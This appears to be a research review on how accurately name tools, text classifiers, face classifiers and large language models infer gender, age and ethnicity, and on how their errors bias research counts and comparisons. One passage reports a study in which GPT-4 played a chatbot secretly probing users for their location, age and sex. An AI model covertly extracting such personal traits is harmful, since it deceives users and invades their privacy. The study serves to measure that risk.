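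Adding human judgement helps only a little. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* describes a program that accepts a name tool's label if the tool is confident enough and otherwise uses the gender that human coders perceive. Checked against survey answers, the program labelled every woman and all but two of the men correctly. It misclassified all 15 non-binary scholars because the name tool had already labelled them as men or women. The coders had recognised three of the 15 as non-binary, but the program never used those judgements, which would still have left the other 12 misclassified.

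*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) summarises a 2019 study in which Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues tested commercial face analysis services on photos people had posted under hashtags naming their gender. The services were consistently less accurate for transgender people than for others, and they also could not label anyone as non-binary.

### Text

*Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2023) tested three public tools that guess an author's gender from English text. uClassify is a commercial service trained on 11,000 blogs, half by men and half by women. Readable is a commercial writing tool, and HackerFactor's Gender Guesser is a free tool that adds up fixed weights for particular words. Readable and HackerFactor advertise 70% accuracy, while uClassify gives no figure.

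The team collected 660,000 comments from 12 Reddit forums and 2.05 million posts from 2,588 Tumblr blogs. The Tumblr labels came from the gender or pronouns listed in bloggers' profiles. The table shows the share of men's and women's comments that each tool labelled correctly. The averages weight men and women equally, so the baseline is 50%.

| Tool | Reddit, men | Reddit, women | Reddit, average | Tumblr, men | Tumblr, women | Tumblr, average |
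|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uClassify | 13.4% | 95.1% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 88.8% | 52.2% |
| Readable | 41.0% | 54.7% | 47.8% | 36.9% | 46.2% | 41.6% |
| HackerFactor | 55.2% | 58.5% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 54.4% | 48.6% |

Readable sometimes answers "neutral", which counts as an error here, so its scores below 50% do not mean that its guesses were worse than chance. None of the three tools came near 70%. Single comments are hard to classify, but people use these tools on short texts.

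All three tools were less accurate for men than for women. The difference was extreme for uClassify, which labelled 87% of men's Reddit comments and 95% of women's as written by women, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. Jaiswal and colleagues could not determine the cause because the company does not publish its training data or weights. The tool may have learned from blogs to associate personal writing with women, and personal writing is also common on Reddit and Tumblr.

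Text models misclassify men more often on some platforms and women more often on others. The Italian models in the EVALITA contest labelled almost all YouTube comments as men's, so their errors fell mostly on women. Chen and colleagues' RoBERTa model misgendered more men than women on online conversations, but equal shares of each on blogs. A model that has learned little about gender on a platform tends to give nearly everyone the same label, so most of the people it misclassifies are of the other gender.

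uClassify labelled more than 91% of comments by non-binary people as female, and Readable labelled at least 47% as female and another 16% to 18% as neutral. HackerFactor's labels were split almost evenly between male and female. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the tools reinforce a belief that non-binary people are effeminate. The uClassify results are weak evidence for this, since the tool also labelled most men as women. On Reddit, its rate of female labels for non-binary writers was between its rates for men and for women.

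To show that a tool could do better, Jaiswal and colleagues trained BERT, a network that Chen and colleagues also tested, to choose between the labels male, female and non-binary. When trained and tested on Reddit, it was right 84.4% of the time overall and for 93% of the non-binary comments. On Tumblr, it was right 67.1% of the time overall and 66% of the time for non-binary users' text. When it was trained on one platform and tested on the other, its overall accuracy fell to between 37% and 38%. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for about 36% of the Reddit comments.

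They then tried a compromise that a real platform might use. They trained the model on Tumblr, trained it further on 5,000 Reddit comments for each gender, and tested it on other Reddit comments. Overall accuracy rose to 77%, with 90% for non-binary writers and 72% for men and women. In the reverse direction, from Reddit to Tumblr, the extra training raised overall accuracy only to 52%, with about 62% for non-binary writers.

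The 90% probably overstates how well the model recognises non-binary people. Just over 20% of the Reddit comments had a self-reported label. For the rest, the team assumed that everyone commenting in a forum for men, women or non-binary people belonged to that group. Seven of the 12 forums were for non-binary people, where members often discussed pronouns and gender identity. A model could therefore get a high score by recognising the forum's usual subject. Such a model might fail on a non-binary person writing about cooking, or label a parent asking about a child's pronouns as non-binary.

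The Tumblr results support this suspicion. Bloggers there supplied all the labels themselves, and accuracy for non-binary writers was 27 points lower than on Reddit. Even the 66% may be too high, because the team split comments, not bloggers, into training and test sets, so the model could have learned to recognise individual writers. Only 230 of the bloggers were men, with about 1,500 posts each.

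When few users are non-binary, adding a non-binary label can also create a new problem, in which most people given that label are men or women. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users are non-binary, and a model recognises nine of them but also labels 5% of the other 990 as non-binary. About 50 men and women would get that label, so only nine of the roughly 59 people labelled non-binary would be non-binary. This problem does not appear in Jaiswal and colleagues' data because non-binary writers supplied more than a quarter of the Reddit comments.

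### Faces

The best-known evidence on faces is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling in 2017. Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women. In one US government collection, they were 4.4% of the people, so a classifier that misgendered a third of them would lose only about 1.5 points of overall accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the photos by skin type on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and recorded perceived gender from names, titles and appearance.

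Wang and colleagues later ran M3 on the same images. The table shows the share of each group that each tool misgendered.

| Tool | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++, 2017 | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM, 2017 | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| M3, 2019 | 14.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

These differences were not visible in the three companies' overall accuracies, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. Poor photographs were not the main cause. The South African photos were of good quality and included both lighter and darker people, yet every error that Microsoft's classifier made on them was on a darker-skinned woman. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the classifiers' training data may have included too few people with faces or styles of dress like these women's. Within months, all three companies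 released new versions that had much lower error rates for darker-skinned women.

M3 misgendered darker-skinned women more often than any other group, although less often than the 2017 products had. It labelled about 38 of the 270 darker-skinned women as men. It also labelled about 316 darker-skinned men correctly, which was nearly all of them, but because of the errors on women, only 89.3% of the darker-skinned people it labelled as men were men. Wang and colleagues state that M3 was least accurate on darker-skinned men, which is true only of precision, the share of "man" labels that were right. The comparison is easy to get wrong because *Gender Shades* reports the share of each group classified correctly under a name that usually means precision.

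Average accuracy for gender is now close to perfect on some face collections, but a small group could still have a high error rate. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on numerical descriptions of faces from general image models, and most reached about 99.9% accuracy for gender on AgeDB, a standard collection.

Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) offer a better test for such gaps in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. They paid 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries and territories for 10,318 images and asked them for their pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. The pronouns are self-reported, though they are not the same as gender.

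The team used the images to test two general models, CLIP, which matches images with captions, and BLIP-2, which answers questions about images. BLIP-2 assigned the wrong gender about five times as often to people who use "she" as to people who use "he". CLIP made more errors when someone's hair did not fit a stereotype, such as a long-haired person who uses "he". It also chose a caption that left gender unspecified for 69% of the people who use "he", compared with 38% of those who use "she", but it assigned the wrong gender to more of those who use "she". Which group fares worse therefore depends on whether an evaluator counts a missing label as an error. Both models are older, so these figures do not describe the newest systems.

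Facial expression may matter as well as hair. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three open-source face classifiers on portraits that an image generator had made from prompts. InsightFace identified gender correctly for 84.8% of the women described in the prompt as happy, but for 28.5% of those described as unhappy. DeepFace's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 11.3% between the same two groups. Some of these errors may come from the image generator, since the "correct" gender was taken from the prompt. On images from a newer generator, some classifiers improved and others got worse.

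Auditors are checking more combinations of traits and circumstances. *CIFA* (2026) looks for groups defined by both demographics and the setting of a photo, because a classifier can fail on a combination that checks of race and gender alone would miss. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) traces much of the remaining gap between groups to unbalanced training photos. It reports that reweighting the data and penalising unequal error rates during training narrowed the gaps while keeping accuracy competitive.

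Errors can also arise before a classifier guesses gender, when the software looks for a face in the photo. Xiang and colleagues found that face detectors worked better for people who use "she" than for people who use "he". For one detector, a major reason was its trouble with bald men. A tool that combines such a detector with a classifier like BLIP-2 would leave out more men and misgender more women.

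## Do large language models close the gaps?

Large language models close some of the gaps. Given a name or profile, they match or beat the older tools, at least for people with Western names. Given only prose, their accuracy depends on whether the writer has left a clue, such as a mention of "my husband". Where such clues are rare, accuracy in recent tests ranged from about 50% to 76%, and many models predict one gender far too often, as the older text tools did. There is little evidence on languages other than English.

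### What a language model changes

Developers had to train older text models on labelled users, usually from one platform and in one language, and much of the lost accuracy came from using those models elsewhere. A large language model doesn't need this training, and it can read dozens of languages, so a project no longer needs a separate classifier for each. It can also decline to answer when the evidence is weak.

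None of this guarantees accurate labels. Whether a model declines to assign a label depends on the model and the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 left more than nine in ten romanised Chinese names unlabelled, but the models in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* answered even when they had almost no information.

That team created 48 fictional X accounts and asked models with web access to guess each owner's traits. X suspended 21 of the accounts, leaving only a name and photo visible. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and a web-browsing version of Meta's Llama 3 labelled the suspended accounts anyway. These models identified gender about as accurately for the suspended accounts as for the others, which suggests that they relied mainly on names. A model from the French company Mistral also gave answers, but most were wrong. When the team asked it to explain a choice,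 it replied that it could not read individual accounts.

### The first large demonstration

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of how well language models infer personal traits from text. They gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess up to eight traits for each user. GPT-4 matched 97.8% of the gender labels and 78.3% of the age labels. It also picked up on small clues, such as placing the writer of a comment about a "hook turn" in Melbourne, a city known for that traffic manoeuvre.

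GPT-4's 97.8% accuracy applies only to users whose gender a careful reader could work out. The researchers wrote the labels themselves after reading each profile and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. They recorded a gender for 311 of the 520 users and tested the models on the 279 labels rated 3 or higher, where GPT-4 made about six mistakes. The comments also came from forums the team chose because people there were likely to reveal personal details.

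In a second experiment, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play both a chatbot that secretly tried to learn users' location, age and sex, and the users, who were told not to reveal this information. The chatbot guessed the user's sex correctly 67.9% of the time. Real people may be better or worse than GPT-4 at hiding their sex, so this figure is only a rough indication of how often a chatbot would guess correctly when people try to hide it.

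More encouragingly, Staab and colleagues report in the same study that GPT-4 beat every earlier method by a significant margin on data from PAN's 2018 contest, which included 100 tweets per user. Given that much text, a language model can apparently outperform classifiers built for the task.

### Names and profiles

The clearest improvement over older tools is on social media profiles. Yang and colleagues also ran three older tools on the 263 American X users discussed earlier in connection with GPT-5. M3 reads names, bios and photos. GenderPerformer and a 2015 method by Aaron Jaech and Mari Ostendorf guess gender from usernames.

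| Information given | Tool | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy (three groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, bio and photo | GPT-5 | 98% | 66% |
| Names, bio and photo | M3 | 94% | 51% |
| Username only | GPT-5 | 91% | – |
| Username only | GenderPerformer | 84% | – |
| Username only | Jaech and Ostendorf | 78% | – |

The study attributes the first row to GPT-5, although its main experiment used GPT-4o for photos. The four-point lead over M3 on gender amounts to about ten people. The 13-point lead over Jaech and Ostendorf's method is more substantial and suggests that GPT-5 can interpret unusual usernames that older tools cannot.

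Age was much harder to infer. With six age groups to choose from, GPT-5 identified the right one for 35% of users from their names alone, although 77% of its guesses were in the right group or an adjacent one. Its accuracy rose to 44% with a bio, 51% with one tweet and 52% with three tweets, and GPT-4o reached 58% when the team added the photo. From names alone, GPT-5 got age, gender and race all right for only 23% of users, and GPT-4o did so for 49% with everything included. A researcher who wants to study Black women over 55 needs all three to be right at once, so 98% accuracy on gender alone is not enough.

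These users all posted in English, and their gender was easy to determine. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* reports a tougher test on 1,384 X users who had stated their gender in a 2018 survey, as well as a test on fictional accounts. Most of the people surveyed lived in the UK, the US, Canada, Spain, Italy or Portugal. GPT-4o and o3 inferred gender more reliably than the other traits. GPT-4o was about equally accurate for women and men, but o3 was clearly more accurate for men. The small Llama model, run only on the fictional accounts, labeled none of them female.

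### Speeches without a name attached

Models do much worse when the text is impersonal. In one comparison from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), a classifier trained to infer gender from text had an average F1 score of 0.694. Llama 3.1, given only a prompt, scored 0.494, about the same as random guessing (0.495). On age, Llama 3.1 did worse than random guessing (0.121 against 0.244).

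Political speeches are a good test because they contain few personal details and the speaker's gender is public. In *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) assembled EuroParlVote, a collection of about 22,000 speeches from the European Parliament. They gave five models the text of a speech and asked for the speaker's gender ("Male" or "Female"), a confidence score and a reason. Men gave 59% of the 1,548 speeches in the test set, so always answering "Male" would be 59% accurate.

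The models were right between 60.0% and 65.2% of the time. The table also gives error rates by group, which the researchers published for Llama. For the other models, the rates are calculated from the published accuracy, F1 scores and share of men. The last column weights women and men equally, so its baseline is 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | Women misgendered | Men misgendered | Accuracy, equal weights |
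|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0% | 71% | 18% | 55% |
| Mistral Large | 63.6% | 64% | 17% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.2% | 55% | 21% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 29% | 46% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64.3% | 32% | 38% | 65% |

Llama and Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download, were heavily biased towards answering "Male". Yang, Han and Baldwin's conclusion that proprietary models are fairer to women holds for GPT-4o and Claude but not for Gemini, which misgendered more than half of the women. GPT-4o did well on women partly because it answered "Female" so often. It labelled about 56% of the speeches as women's, compared with about 23% for Llama and a true share of 41%.

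The team also trained Llama and Mistral Large further on labelled speeches using LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model. This did not reduce gender bias in either model.

Yang, Han and Baldwin suggest that formal political language hides the speaker's gender, and earlier results on parliaments partly support them. Models trained by Miok and colleagues did poorly on British and French speeches but well on Czech and Slovene ones, where verbs mark the speaker's gender. EuroParlVote covers all 24 official EU languages, including Czech and Slovene, but the accuracy figures pool all the languages, so it is unclear whether the five models missed the gendered endings or too few speeches contained them to raise the average.

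### Song lyrics and the North American default

In *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling*, Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 10,808 songs by 2,973 solo singers. The models had to guess each singer's gender and ethnicity, with ethnicity defined as one of six world regions. The team translated non-English lyrics into English, which removed most grammatical signs of gender. They balanced the test sets so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time for gender and about 17% for ethnicity.

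They introduced two measures of how unevenly a model treats groups. The simpler one, Recall Divergence, is based on the share of each group's members that the model recognises. It is the average distance of these shares from their mean, divided by the mean. A score of 0 means the model recognises every group equally well.

The other measure, Modality Accuracy Divergence, applies the same formula to each group's accuracy, which is the share of all songs for which the model is right about whether the singer belongs to that group. Wrongly putting a European singer in the North American group therefore lowers the accuracy of both groups.

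In a made-up example, a test set has 100 songs from each of the six regions. A model correctly identifies the region of 90 North American singers and of 30 singers from each other region. It labels the ten North Americans it misses as European, and all the other singers it gets wrong as North American.

- **Recall Divergence:** The mean share recognised is 40%. North America is 50 points above the mean and the other five regions are 10 points below it, so the average distance is 16.7 points. Dividing by 40 gives 0.42.
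- **Modality Accuracy Divergence:** The model is wrong about North American membership for 360 of the 600 songs (10 missed and 350 wrongly added), so its accuracy for that group is 40%. Accuracy is 86.7% for Europe and 88.3% for each of the other four regions, and the mean is 80%. The average distance from the mean is 13.3 points, and dividing by 80 gives 0.17.

North America has the best score on the first measure and the worst on the second, because the model recognises nearly all North Americans but also labels hundreds of other people as North American. With only two groups, such as men and women, the second measure is always 0, since every mistake counts against both groups equally.

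The table gives the results for a prompt that told the models what to look for and asked them to explain their answers.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Recall Divergence, gender | Ethnicity accuracy | Recall Divergence, ethnicity | Modality Accuracy Divergence, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 55% | 0.55 | 19% | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 56% | 0.21 | 27% | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 0.20 | 32% | 0.69 | 0.14 |
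| Ministral 8B | 65% | 0.41 | 30% | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 0.25 | 33% | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 0.08 | 41% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 76% | 0.21 | 41% | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A model can have low divergence because it is similarly inaccurate for every group. DeepSeek 1.5B had the lowest divergence scores for ethnicity because it was close to guessing for every region. Gemma, by contrast, was the most even on gender and also among the most accurate.

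Ministral's accuracy of 65% and divergence of 0.41 imply that it recognised about 92% of the women and 38% of the men, because it answered "woman" too often. Mistral Small's scores imply about 92% and 60%. On parliamentary speeches, Mistral Large leaned strongly towards "man". Models from one company can therefore lean towards opposite genders on different kinds of writing, as the Italian models in the EVALITA contest did.

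The models followed familiar gender associations, tending to answer "woman" for songs they rated as emotional or romantic and "man" for songs they rated high on slang, swearing and success. Gemma attributed Eminem's "Beautiful Pain" to a woman because of its vulnerability and emotional depth, although the error is more understandable because the song includes verses by a woman, the singer Sia.

For ethnicity, four of the seven models (Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Mistral Small) recognised most North American singers but also labelled many singers from elsewhere as North American. The fewer cultural references a model identified in a song, the more likely it was to answer "North America". Lafargue and colleagues interpret this as a default that models depart from only when they find a clear clue. For example, the models placed the New Zealand singer Hayley Westenra in Oceania in only 9% of cases,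 but the figure was 90% for "Pokarekare Ana", which mentions a New Zealand river.

Changing the prompt helped some models. The team had noticed that wrong explanations often cited a song's theme or emotions, so they told the models to ignore both when guessing ethnicity. Llama's accuracy rose from 32% to 42% and its Recall Divergence fell from 0.69 to 0.46, but Qwen's results barely changed.

These results come from small models, which Lafargue and colleagues chose partly because larger ones are more likely to have memorised lyrics and recognise the singer. Singers often perform words that someone else wrote, so some apparent mistakes may be correct guesses about the songwriter.

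### Age and three short texts

Models can also infer the wrong demographics from a person's writing style. Lee (2026) tested this in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* with three students' handwritten answers to an extra-credit question about happiness on a biology exam. A 17-year-old boy wrote a formal, cautious answer about the concept of happiness, a 28-year-old woman wrote about feeling at home and having enough to eat, and a 45-year-old man joked about hockey tickets.

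Lee gave six models all three answers and the three labels (male 17, female 28 and male 45) and asked them to match each answer to its label. Random matching would get a third of the labels right on average. In a separate condition, the models estimated each writer's age without seeing the labels. Lee counted an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years of his age or gave a range that included 17.

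| Model | Labels matched correctly | Average stated confidence | Boy's answer matched correctly | Boy's age estimated correctly without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 10% | 0% |

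The three weakest models attributed the boy's answer to the 28-year-old woman in 72 of 126 trials, getting both his gender and his age wrong. Each label combined the two traits, so the test cannot separate age errors from gender errors.

When Lee added to the prompt that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. A sentence reminding the models that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but had no effect on the three weakest models. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were on average more confident when they were wrong, so keeping only their most confident answers would have made the labels worse. Only GPT-5.6 Sol ever declined to answer, which it did in 15 sessions.

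Three texts can show that this mistake happens, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how often. Lee ran more than a thousand sessions, which measure how consistently each model treats the same three answers but do not add any writers. A tool that is right about only 37% of writers would still be right about all three of a randomly chosen trio one time in twenty. These three were also not chosen at random, because Lee studied them as a case in which style contradicts age. A model that relies on typical patterns would fail on this boy even if it were right about most teenagers. Lee says that the figures are not estimates of a general error rate. The study also had no human comparison, and the signed originals have been lost, so nobody can check the recorded ages against them.

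A larger test suggests that the difficulty with age is general. In *SPARC* (2026), models read transcripts of speech and judged whether two speakers belonged to the same age group. Performance was measured by equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects pairs equally often. When the speakers talked about different topics, the rate was 45.9% for GPT-5-mini and 48.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Names, photos and mentions of school or retirement reveal a person's age much better than style does.

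### Languages other than English

No published study seems to have given a large language model the same kind of prose in several languages and reported how accurately it infers author gender in each. EuroParlVote pools 24 languages, Lafargue and colleagues translated everything into English, and Yang and colleagues used only English-language profiles. The claim that language models remove the accuracy gap between languages is therefore untested.

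Translating the text first does not avoid the problem. When Lafargue and colleagues retranslated the non-English songs with a different model, performance on gender differed by about 20% on average between the two versions. Some of the apparent difference between singers may therefore come from the translation model.

*Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* reports that GPT-4o mini averaged 93.7% accuracy in inferring gender from Japanese names, based on samples of 50 male and 50 female names per list. The researchers then used the model to estimate the share of women among book authors over many decades. They could not test it on those authors because most were too obscure for their gender to be found online. Names from a modern list may be easier than those of authors born a century ago, so the model's accuracy on the book authors' names is unknown.

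Tests of general comprehension give a reason to expect large language models to infer gender unevenly across languages. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compares models with people in a range of languages. The odds that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly were about 3.4 times as high in Spanish as in Arabic, although people did about equally well in both. DeepSeek also did worse in Japanese than in Arabic, while people did better. A model that misunderstands more of a text will probably miss more clues about its author, though nobody has measured how much this affects gender inference.

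### Would newer models do better?

Most of the models in these tests are out of date. Staab and colleagues used models from 2023, and EuroParlVote used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the November 2024 version of Mistral Large. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5 with several later models. Even the strongest models in Lee's July 2026 study already have successors. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and Google now has Gemini 4.

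There are good reasons to expect newer models to do better. In Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol matched 63% of the labels, while GPT-4o, released by the same company two years earlier, matched 25%. Larger models also did better than smaller ones in the Reddit and lyrics tests. But DeepSeek V4, one of the newer models Lee tested, had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, so progress depends on the developer as well as the release date.

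Better models can only use information that is in the text. In the Dutch guessing game, neither the players nor the classifier recognised the gender of about one Twitter user in ten, and a short speech on fisheries policy may reveal even less. For names and profiles, there is a strong case for using a current language model where names are clearly gendered, since even GPT-5 beat the older tools. For impersonal prose, the available results are too weak to justify labelling individual people, and a newer model's advantage remains to be measured. Rerunning EuroParlVote with current models and reporting errors by language and gender would show how much of the low accuracy came from the models and how much from the speeches.

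## What do the errors do to research findings?

Researchers usually infer gender to estimate a total or a comparison, such as the share of women among a journal's authors or the difference between men's and women's views of a vaccine. Women mislabeled as men and men mislabeled as women rarely cancel out, even across thousands of people. These errors distort the share of women, usually make men and women look more alike than they are, and can produce a difference where none exists. Researchers can correct much of this distortion, most reliably by checking the gender of a few hundred people independently.

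### Counting women

Suppose a share *p* of the people on a list are women, and a tool misgenders a share *e_w* of the women and *e_m* of the men. The label "woman" goes to the women the tool gets right and the men it gets wrong, so the measured share of women, *q*, is

*q* = *p*(1 − *e_w*) + (1 − *p*)*e_m*

Take a list of 1,000 authors, 400 of them women, and the error rates that Lockhart and colleagues measured for Chinese scholars, 43% for women and 13% for men:

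| | Labelled woman | Labelled man |
|---|---|---|
| 400 women | 228 | 172 |
| 600 men | 78 | 522 |
| Total | 306 | 694 |

The measured share is 30.6%, although the true share is 40%. At error rates of 8% and 2%, which are close to the tool's rates for scholars in general, the measured share is 38.0%.

The count of women can also come out too high. On a list where 4% are women, error rates of 8% for women and 2% for men give a measured share of 5.6%, because the tool labels more men as women than women as men. The two kinds of mistake balance when the true share of women is *p* = *e_m* / (*e_w* + *e_m*), which is 20% for these rates. The tool undercounts women above that share and overcounts them below it.

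*Global method for gender profile estimation from distribution of first names* (Antonoyiannakis, Chaté and colleagues, 2023) shows the same effect when a researcher adds up name probabilities instead of labels. In a simulated list of 100,000 Brazilian names, 4% of them women's, adding the probabilities gave an estimate of 5.7%. The paper gives the example of a gentlemen's club with a member called Carol. About 99% of Carols in US records are women, so a tool would count one woman in a club that has none.

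The errors also distort comparisons between lists. If the error rates are the same for two fields, the measured difference in their shares of women is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *e_w* − *e_m*. Error rates of 8% and 2% shrink the difference by a tenth, and rates of 43% and 13% shrink it by more than half. If the error rates differ, the comparison can show a change that never happened. Suppose women write 40% of a journal's articles every year, among Chinese and other authors alike, while the share of Chinese authors rises from 10% to 40%. If the higher pair of rates applies to Chinese authors and the lower pair to everyone else, the measured share of women falls from 37.3% to 35.0%.

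### Comparing women with men

Suppose the 600 men on the list of 1,000 average 100 on some outcome, such as citations, and the 400 women average 80. The people labelled as women are 228 women and 78 men, who average 85.1. Those labelled as men are 522 men and 172 women, who average 95.0. The measured gap is therefore about 9.9, although the true gap is 20. If 8% of women and 2% of men were mislabelled, the measured gap would be about 18.3.

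Labelling errors shrink the measured gap between women and men by an amount that depends on the share of correct labels in each labelled group. Here 74.5% of the "woman" labels and 75.2% of the "man" labels are correct. Adding the two and subtracting 100% gives 49.7%, the share of the true gap that remains.

This arithmetic assumes that a tool's mistakes have nothing to do with the outcome. When a model reads people's posts and the researcher then studies the same posts, that assumption is hard to defend. Suppose the vaccine researcher has 500 men and 500 women, and 30% of each group mention their children. The model treats such mentions as a sign of a woman:

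| | Mention children | Labelled woman | Do not mention children | Labelled woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 men | 150 | 75 | 350 | 35 |
| 500 women | 150 | 135 | 350 | 245 |

The model labels 77% of these people correctly, about the same accuracy as the classifier that Argamon and colleagues built for blogs. Of the people it labels as women, 43% mention their children, compared with 18% of those it labels as men. The researcher would report a 25-point gender difference that does not exist.

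Chen and colleagues' model made this kind of mistake when it mislabelled men who wrote about shoes and women who wrote about games. Using names or profiles avoids the circularity, which is one reason Wang and colleagues kept posts out of M3. Even highly accurate models can mislead researchers. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, cite research in which models with precision above 90% reversed the direction of a result.

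### Correcting a count with known error rates

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula for *q* recovers the true share:

*p* = (*q* − *e_m*) / (1 − *e_w* − *e_m*)

For the first example this is (30.6% − 13%) / 44%, or 40%. The correction works only with error rates that apply to the list in question. Correcting the same 30.6% with the rates of 8% and 2% gives 31.8%, which is barely closer to the true share. The opposite mistake is worse. Correcting a list with a measured share of 38.0% using the rates for Chinese scholars gives 56.8% women, which is further from the true share than the uncorrected figure.

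Published error rates are unreliable for use in other studies because they vary so much with the tool and its data. *Inferring gender from first names* reports rates for 32,968 authors of clinical trials. Genderize.io misgendered 3.2% of the women and 1.9% of the men it labelled. The R package "gender" misgendered 1.0% of the women and 2.6% of the men when it used US Social Security records, but 8.8% and 2.8% when it used US census records. The same package therefore overcounted women with one set of records and undercounted them with the other, for the same people. Reusing published rates is even riskier for text models, which lean towards "man" on one platform and "woman" on another.

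The correction also magnifies small errors in *q*, because it divides by 1 − *e_w* − *e_m*. On Reddit, uClassify misgendered 4.9% of women's comments and 86.6% of men's, so the divisor is 0.085. An error of one percentage point in *q* then moves the corrected share by about 12 points, so the correction cannot give a usable count when a tool distinguishes men from women this poorly.

Antonoyiannakis and colleagues offer a correction for name lists that needs no error rates. Their method finds the ratio of women to men that best fits all the names on the list and uses it to judge each name. If a list has few Marys and Annas compared with its Johns and Davids, women are probably scarce on it, and an ambiguous name on it probably belongs to a man. For example, a name might have six female bearers for every four male bearers in the general population. If the list has only a sixth as many women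 per man as that population, it would have one woman with that name for every four men, so the chance that a bearer is a woman drops from 60% to 20%.

On the simulated list with 4% women, Antonoyiannakis and colleagues estimated 4.1%. That test was favourable, since they drew the list from the same records that supplied the probabilities. When they analysed American lists with Brazilian records, every method was off by up to about five percentage points, and the records covered 76% of the men but only 70% of the women. They suggest distrusting any estimate when the records cover fewer than about 75% of the people. Their method also assumes that people with a given name on the list differ from those in the population only because men and women joined at different rates. A Chinese name in Pinyin indicates so little about gender that it would contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

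### Using probabilities instead of labels

Many researchers try to avoid the problem by keeping the probabilities instead of assigning each person one gender. A person whose name is 77% female then counts as 0.77 of a woman and 0.23 of a man. This helps with counts when the probabilities fit the people on the list, but it can make comparisons worse.

A made-up example with two names shows why. One hundred people are called A, 90% of them women, and another hundred are called B, 20% of them women. Of the women, 70% support some policy, and of the men, 20%, whichever name they have. So 65 of the people called A support the policy, and 30 of those called B. A researcher who sees only names and answers could compare men and women in three ways:

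- **Hard labels:** Everyone called A counts as a woman and everyone called B as a man. The gap is 65% − 30%, or 35 points.
- **Weighting:** Each person counts partly in both groups. Support is 58.6% among "women" and 33.9% among "men", a gap of 24.7 points.
- **Solving for the two rates:** Name A has 70 points more women than name B and 35 points more support. Each extra point of women therefore adds half a point of support, so a group made up only of women would support the policy 50 points more than a group made up only of men. That is the true gap.

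Weighting gives the correct number of women (110 of 200), while hard labels give 100. But weighting gives the least accurate estimate of the gap in support between men and women, because every supporter called A adds a little support to the men's average, even if that supporter is a woman.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) applies the third approach to race, using a method called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). BIRDiE starts from probabilities calculated by BISG, the standard US method for guessing race. For each racial group, BISG multiplies the group's size by the share of its members who have a given surname and the share who live in a given area, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

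BIRDiE then estimates how common the outcome is in each group, uses each person's outcome to revise that person's probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. If Black voters in a county are mostly Democrats, for example, BIRDiE somewhat raises the probability that a registered Democrat there is Black. In a test on North Carolina voters, the true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing method estimated 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated 48.5.

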